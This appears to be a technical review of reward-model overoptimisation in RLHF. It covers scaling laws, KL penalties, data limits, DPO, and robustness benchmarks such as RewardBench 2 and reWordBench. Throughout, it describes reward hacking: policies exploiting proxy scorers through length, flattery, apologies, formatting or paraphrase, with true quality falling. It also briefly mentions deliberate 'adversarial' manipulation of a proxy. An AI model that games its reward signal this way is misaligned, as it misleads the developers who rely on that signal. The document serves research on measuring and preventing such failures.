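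Near-ties must account for some of that disagreement, since a tiny difference in score can change the winner. But they don't explain why each reward model gave the responses it selected much higher scores than reward models from other pretraining runs did. This gap appeared before reinforcement learning had changed the policy, and choosing the best of 16 responses shifts the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats. When Eisenstein and colleagues then trained a summarisation policy, the reward models' rankings of its responses became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because the policy was adapting to the quirks of the one reward model used to train it.

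### Shortcuts and rare responses

Thorough responses are often long, so preference data may not show whether labellers liked the thoroughness or the length. Suppose they care only about thoroughness, with a weight of 1, and that thoroughness and length always rise together in the data. A reward model fitted with a penalty on large weights, as is common, gives each a weight of 0.5 and still predicts the data perfectly. If the policy then starts padding its responses, length rises without thoroughness, and the padding raises the score half as much as real detail would.

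Bastani and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a model that can represent the truth. In their proof, the data vary too little to separate two features, so the penalty on large weights splits the weight between them. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting designed so that no assignment could raise employment. The fitted models still predicted gains of around 60%.

Length is the best-known of several shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists an authoritative tone and formatting among the traits that can raise a score without improving the answer. A policy can usually produce such traits much more easily than better reasoning, so training tends to amplify them first.

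A reward model can also misjudge rare responses when no feature is misleading. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three possible responses: A, with a true score of 1, and B and C, with true scores of 0. The data compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins its single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If it does, no other comparison contradicts that label, so continued training pushes C's score towards infinity, and a policy with no KL penalty always chooses C.

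Real training runs are finite, but real data contain many rare kinds of response. If there are ten, each as bad as C and compared with A once, there is a 96% chance that at least one is wrongly labelled better than A. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards that kind of response.

Zhu and colleagues' reward model can express the true scores, and enough comparisons of A with C would correct it. The straight line, however, would stay wrong no matter how many short responses people labeled. A developer who sees the score rise while quality falls cannot tell from that alone which problem is the cause, but more labels of the original kind would help only with the first.

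### When a fixed reward model can stay accurate

The derivation no longer holds if some setting of the reward model's weights matches the true preferences. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when such a setting exists, and under some technical conditions, no method can beat an ordinary fit to the original data by more than a constant factor. Ge, Tang and colleagues argue that today's very large models come close to having such a setting, but Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models generally don't.

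In the length example, a reward model that could represent quadratic curves could match the true curve exactly. Noise-free scores at three different lengths would be enough to recover the whole curve, including the fall to 0 at 400 words. If the scores are noisy, Ge and colleagues' formula gives an error variance at 400 words about 4,800 times its average between 50 and 150 words. With a flexible enough reward model, more data can therefore remove an error that would otherwise be permanent, but collecting enough may be impractical.

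Very large networks also have many parameter settings that fit the same data about equally well, which makes the proof's assumption of a single best fit less plausible. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models show how much the scores from such settings can differ once selection begins. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the true preferences, but training may still not find the setting that does.

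A fixed reward model can also stay accurate because its data cover what the policy will write, or because the policy moves little. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, combine these two conditions in one bound, for scores and true quality between 0 and 1:

size of the average error on the policy's responses ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

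C = √(1 + χ²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare in the reward model's data. If the policy's responses have the same distribution as that data, C is 1. If the policy produces only the kinds of response that made up 1% of the data, in their original proportions, C is 10. The bound can be close to the actual error. In Bastani and colleagues' example, a policy confined to the last 1% of the range has an average error of 0.49, and the bound gives 0.58.

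Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. More varied training prompts can shrink only the prompt factor.

C is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence from the reward model's data. That makes C at least 2.7 at 2 nats and at least 148 at 10 nats, where a typical training error of 0.02 guarantees nothing about scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores may still be good at 10 nats, just as the straight line ranked every pair correctly for responses of 150 to 200 words, where the data gave no assurance.

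The usual KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but the starting policy may not have written the labelled responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that in that case the penalty does not address the shift between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. If a developer trains the reward model on public preference data, with responses written by dozens of other models, the policy could stay very close to its starting point and still produce text unlike that data.

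Language models give every possible response some probability, so unlimited samples from the starting policy would cover every response. This allows Ackermann and colleagues to reweight old labels as a remedy. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from tens of thousands of pairs. However, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that reinforcement learning can have performance guarantees even with partial coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

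A scorer that is too simple will be inaccurate even if its training data covers a wide range of responses. A straight line fitted to responses spread evenly between 50 and 400 words slopes slightly downwards, so using it as the reward would train the policy to write the shortest responses it could.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a run in which a fixed scorer remained reliable throughout training. They adjusted the probabilities of a 26-billion-parameter judge, built by their company FuturixAI, using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then froze the judge and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Over 100 steps and 25,600 responses, the gap between the judge's average score and the policy's true accuracy stayed stable. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, the same gain as training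 with the answer key produced.

The conditions favoured the judge because whether an answer is correct is a definite fact that a strong model can often work out, the judge was 15 times the size of the policy, and the run was short, at 100 steps. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were right. Changing the prompts was enough to make the judge overconfident, probably in part because correct answers were much rarer among these problems than in the data used for the adjustment. The policy still improved, but by less than it did with the answer key, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

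## How far a policy can be trained against a fixed reward model

Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge stayed reliable for 100 training steps, but nobody knows whether it would have stayed reliable for 1,000. Finding the point where further training starts to make a policy's responses worse requires measuring their true quality at many stages of training. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some hard, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but as training got harder they became worse while the predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred.

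Each point on that curve required a new batch of human judgements, so there were too few points to fit a formula. Later experiments replaced the human labellers with a model.

### A large reward model in place of the labellers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout.

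They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Best-of-n moves the output distribution by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so the best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats from the starting policy and the best of 60,000 is 10.0 nats.

With d = √KL as the measure of distance, and the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

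best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, so a good fit is weak evidence on its own. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, because they chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

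### Where the gold score peaks

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β and R = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = βd

For best-of-n with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 0.9 when d = 3. This corresponds to 9 nats, or choosing the best of about 22,000 responses. Under the formula, the gain returns to zero at d = 6, or 36 nats. Reaching that point would take about 12 quadrillion responses per prompt, so the compute needed for sampling keeps anyone from going far past the peak.

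Reinforcement learning has no such brake. With α = 0.5, the formula gives these gains for two values of β:

| KL in nats | Gain, β = 0.20 | Gain, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 49 | 0.78 | 1.46 |
| 106 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

Cutting β by a quarter moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the best gain by 73%. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so a slightly better reward model can allow much more training before the peak, and a small error in estimating the ratio can put the predicted peak far from the real one.

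Under the formula, the fraction of the gain lost by training past the best distance doesn't depend on α or β. At twice the best distance, the gain is 2(1 − log 2), or 61%, of its peak, and at e (about 2.7) times the best distance it is zero. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run twice as long as the best length therefore loses about two fifths of its peak gain.

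KL distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL to reach the same gold score, presumably because many of the changes it makes are unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

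### Why noise alone would not make quality fall

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of the ways this happens. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, needs nothing more than noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected quality of a response with proxy score s is

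E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality X has variance 1 and error Z has variance 0.5, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. A third of the apparent gain comes from selecting responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, as in the winner's curse. Expected quality still rises by two thirds of a point for each additional point of score. This kind of noise makes the proxy overestimate quality, but it never makes more training harmful.

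The gold score did fall, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that it was mostly *extremal* Goodhart, which here means the covariate shift already described. They think regressional Goodhart explains the gap between the proxy's slope and α, and extremal Goodhart explains most of β. This is an interpretation of two fitted constants, and they ran no experiment to separate the two causes. They also describe *adversarial* Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

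### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models did better on both counts. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size of proxy reward model, and β fell smoothly as the size increased. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which studied creative writing with newer models, found that increasing the reward model's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter reward model with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the gold rating from 1467 to 1630 Elo points, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

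More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Large reward models needed as many comparisons as tiny ones to do much better than chance, which seems odd. Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this, so the threshold may be specific to their setup.

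Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although the larger one started higher and gained less. Only these two sizes were compared. In the creative-writing study, with judges trained to reason before giving a verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the run, at about step 460, for the two smaller ones. With judges that gave a verdict directly, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. The two studies do not strictly conflict, since the first measures distance in nats and the second in steps, but steps matter more to a developer deciding when to stop a run.

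### What a KL penalty changes

The usual defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it did very little. When they trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, as early stopping would have. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. They add that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and most of their PPO settings were defaults.

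In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, the penalty did prevent overoptimisation once its weight β reached 0.2, but it clearly lowered the final gold score. When they scored responses cautiously with five reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

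A third experiment contradicts the equivalence with early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 policies on general instructions, tuned the strength of each method and stopped the runs early in every condition. If a penalty did no more than stop a run early, it should have added nothing. It added between 4 and 9 percentage points to the win rate against reference responses:

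| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation, which the paper proposes, penalises the policy for settling where a small change in its weights would change the score sharply, on the theory that a reward model's errors often look like narrow spikes. It beat the KL penalty even though it does not hold the policy near its starting point. In a separate summarisation experiment with a gold model, periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy gave higher gold scores than any fixed penalty strength did at the same distance from the starting policy.

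Whether a penalty helps seems to depend on how easily the policy can exploit the scorer. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics with a small language model as judge. Its accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Several developers of recent models have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

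*ARMOR (2026)*, which tests penalties at the stage where overoptimisation sets in, points to a weakness in the penalty. A policy can collapse onto a shortcut and incur only a small penalty if the starting policy already used that shortcut occasionally. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses open with flattery. With β at 0.1, a policy that produces only those responses, in their original proportions, loses just 0.3 points of reward to the penalty. If the reward model overrates flattery by more than that, the collapse increases the policy's reward even after the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also suppresses useful changes.

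A penalty can also be too strong for the length of the run. In the creative-writing study, the weakest of five penalty settings gave the best peak gold rating, 1122 Elo points against 378 for the strongest. Those runs lasted only 260 steps and stayed within about 1 nat of the starting policy, so they may have ended before a weak penalty could do harm. The study's training method uses β differently from PPO, so its β values are not comparable with PPO's. A developer has to tune the penalty for each reward model and run length, and can only do so by paying for fresh judgements of the true quality of the policy's responses.

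### How much another million comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the best gain that any method could achieve. For M comparisons and a budget of K nats, it grows in proportion to

√min{log M, K}

In their theory, each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The starting policy chooses without regard to quality. A trained policy may use the M comparisons and may move at most K nats, and its average gain Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

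Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Let f be t times (quality − μ), for some positive number t. The starting policy's choices are unrelated to quality, so its average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). This gives

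tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality is μ. Even with the exact quality of every compared response, a policy could do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones. The best of N normal draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Adding 1 inside the logarithm covers prompts for which no compared response is any good.

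One can get close to this bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, then choosing the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This uses up the M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M is large. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law, because a response's share of wins still stabilizes over many comparisons.

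Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, used it to rank 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Replacing √log M with log M, √M or M reduced this to 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1% respectively. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M for that proxy, but √log M was significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically is therefore much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm.

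When data is the limit, the law makes extra comparisons a poor bargain. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the gain by

√( log 1,000,000 / log 10,000 ) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

or 22% more gain for a hundred times the data. At 67 cents a label, the extra 990,000 comparisons would cost about $660,000. The percentage is rough. If only one compared response in a hundred suits a given prompt, so that p = 0.01, the full bound rises by 37%, since a small dataset then has hardly anything to offer for most prompts. The fitted curves also include a constant, a, which the simple ratio leaves out, and the experiment stopped at 300,000 comparisons.

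Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the measured benefit of more comparisons must therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a smaller benefit.

Reward model accuracy also improves slowly with more data. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 1.8 points.

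The new law levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because it describes the best that any method could do with the data. The reward model in the proof gives each response its expected quality given the comparisons, so for any policy the average score equals the average true quality, and one cannot rise while the other falls. Overoptimisation is therefore avoidable in this idealised setting, although Lambert's *Over Optimization* calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a learned model. β measures how far trained networks fall short of the ideal.

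The law also suggests a KL limit of about log(pM), or 9 nats for 10,000 comparisons if p is 1. This limit applies to selecting among the starting policy's responses. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and PPO needs far more KL for the same gain, so 9 nats would be much too strict for a PPO run.

### What a gold model can show about people

Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. A person would have marked that answer wrong, but its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold curve for this riddle shows a recovery.

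A gold model gives an experiment an exact standard of truth that is easy to query. Researchers can use it to show that a policy can exploit the difference between two reward models, and to compare the effects of size, data and penalties under controlled conditions. It cannot reveal an error that the gold and proxy models share, and each study drew its models from a single family, GPT-3 for Gao and colleagues and Qwen3 for the creative-writing study. In the creative-writing study, 94% of one policy's stories began with the same line at the point where its gold rating peaked. The gold model had been trained on Reddit votes on stories by people, and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. Presumably, its training had never included penalising a thousand stories for opening alike.

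The same study checked the gold model's verdicts with a different, larger judge. The gold model had rated policies trained by direct-verdict judges above those trained by reasoning judges, by 135 and 269 Elo points in the two settings checked. The larger judge preferred the direct-verdict policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Eighty comparisons are too few to settle which judge is right, and the larger judge was also a Qwen3 model, but policies that differ greatly under one gold model may differ much less under another judge.

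A simulated labeller can often agree with people and still produce different results in training. *AlpacaFarm (2023)* trained policies on labels from people, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped. The GPT-4 labeller agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but policies trained on its labels showed no overoptimisation. Policies trained on the human labels or the noisy pool's labels improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. Someone relying on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO.

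*AlpacaFarm* attributes this partly to label consistency. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a single human label, and inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. Noise cannot be the whole cause, since Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels and their policies still overoptimised, perhaps because most of their proxy reward models were much smaller than the gold reward model. But the peak could easily come later in an experiment with noise-free labels than in one with human labels.

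Lambert describes a design from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that relies more directly on human preferences. They split a set of these preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Neither model can detect a mistake that the labellers made throughout the dataset, such as choosing answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and intentions as the main thing their own experiment leaves out.

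Stiennon and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* both observed the rise and fall with human judges, so the pattern does not depend on gold models. The numerical constants, however, come from gold-model experiments. A developer has no good reason to trust a safe distance in nats from such an experiment when using a reward model trained on human judgments.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

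Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The policy thus acts as its own reward model, so it has no separate scorer to exploit. The preference data stay fixed during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the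 data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once.

An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this can happen. There are three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with either. The DPO loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's, so if the two start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they remain so. A policy that splits its responses evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so can one that almost always writes C.

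## How robustness is tested, and whether the tests predict training results

Finding the point where a policy starts to get worse requires a training run and a trusted measure of quality. A developer choosing among reward models would rather test them before training, on fixed sets of responses. Some tests alter the text and measure how much accuracy drops, while others use harder or newer examples. These tests are useful only if the reward models that do well on them also train better policies.

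### Altered words and translated summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. In one experiment they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, at gradually increasing rates. In another they translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

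The tests measured accuracy, which is how often the better summary gets the higher score, and calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring summary is better. The *expected calibration error* is found by sorting pairs into ten bands by confidence and averaging the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of pairs. If a reward model is 90% confident on the 100 pairs in a band and right on 75 of them, the gap for that band is 15 points.

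| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Random word changes also did more harm in responses than in prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected, so the reward model must have scored many summaries with little regard to the post. Mild changes to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, and the model was most overconfident at this level. Heavy changes lowered confidence too, and calibration became better than on unaltered text. Results on the translations resembled those on text with about 15% of its words changed.

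Random word changes are a poor model of how a policy changes in training, and LeVine and colleagues say that these changes don't represent any real-world shift. A policy in training usually keeps writing fluent sentences. Random changes also affect responses regardless of their quality or score, while reinforcement learning favours responses that the reward model overrates. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model handles damaged text, and probably understates the harm from text that training has selected for its score. At the highest rates of alteration, it isn't clear that the original label still holds, because neither summary makes sense.

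The same study tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, with a quantity called the energy score:

S = −log( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

A high S means that both responses score low, which is treated as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given one pair with translated summaries and one without, S was higher for the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. S would be even less reliable as a warning during reinforcement learning, because training raises the policy's scores and so lowers S, which would make an overoptimised policy look more and more familiar.

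### RewardBench 2

In the original RewardBench, a reward model chooses between two responses, and the best models had passed 95% by the end of 2024. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot, and the team checked them for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest.

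With one right response and three wrong ones, guessing scores 25%, and this format alone lowers scores considerably. If a reward model ranks the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, it ranks that response above all three 73% of the time (0.9³). Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original test, because of both the format and harder questions.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
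|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a rubric requires | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
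| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, had the highest average in the 2025 paper, 84.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor still used it as their comparison in 2026. On 1,723 of the benchmark's items, it scored 89.4% and their own judge scored 85.2%. Their scoring method differed from the 2025 paper's, so neither figure is comparable with the 84.1.

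The average gives each domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. A typical Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." Every valid answer should score above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should be wider than the spread among the valid ones. If red scores 2.0, green 0.5 and brown 0.3, the ranking is perfect, but a policy trained on these scores gains 1.5 by switching from green to red and only 0.2 by switching from brown to green, so it learns to say red every time.

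Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with responses from only one or two language models would therefore favour some reward models, which is why RewardBench 2 includes responses from 20.

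### The same meaning in other words

A reward model should give nearly the same score to two wordings of the same answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this on ten leading reward models by rewriting RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The table gives accuracy before and after rewriting for three of the models, all of which predate Skywork-Reward-V2. The last model in the table is generative.

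| Rewrite | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
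| Right code marked "bad", wrong code marked "good" | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The format swap tests the known flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always puts the answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 22 points, so many of its choices had depended on format. It still did better than chance, so its choices must also have depended partly on the mathematics. Another reward model, InternLM2-20B, lost no points.

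A policy is unlikely to produce look-alike letters. Comments that praise the code are more likely to appear by chance, and a policy could learn to add them if they raised its score. Paraphrases are the most relevant to ordinary training, because a policy can word the same answer in thousands of ways and reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring wordings more common. The measured drop for paraphrases is probably somewhat too large, because Llama 3 70B wrote them and may have blurred the small difference that made one response better.

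The rewrites also changed how the reward models ranked by accuracy. Of the seven non-generative models, the one that ranked first on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, by minimising

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where s is the human rating of response y, y′ is a paraphrase of it, and α is 10. Compared with a model trained in the ordinary way, this one was less accurate on the original RewardBench in all four categories. On the hard chat questions, for instance, it scored 66.4% against 70.6%. After the rewrites it was ahead there, at 57.7% against 54.1%.

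The paraphrase-trained reward model also led to better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in one experiment fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so people might see a smaller difference. Still, a developer relying on the original benchmark would have chosen the other reward model.

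### Whether a higher score means a better policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for a general relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each on data with a different share of its labels flipped. Each in turn served as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they computed how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

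share = (gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

If the policy scores 1.0 before training, 3.0 after training on the gold model and 2.5 after training on the proxy, then training on the proxy produces 75% of the gain from training on the gold model.

The correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so a straight-line relation with accuracy explains 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Accuracy is informative, but reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. When the most accurate of nine proxies was chosen, the average of one divided by its policy's rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A random choice would average 0.31, and a perfect one would score 1.

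The choice of test pairs also matters. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the outcome depends on fine distinctions among the top responses. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. That makes sense for best-of-n, since rescaling all the scores changes a reward model's calibration but not which response it ranks first.

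These reward models all came from the same language model and differed mainly in label noise, so the experiment leaves out many of the ways real ones differ. Malik and colleagues covered a wider range by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between the results and RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models in PPO training of a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks before training.

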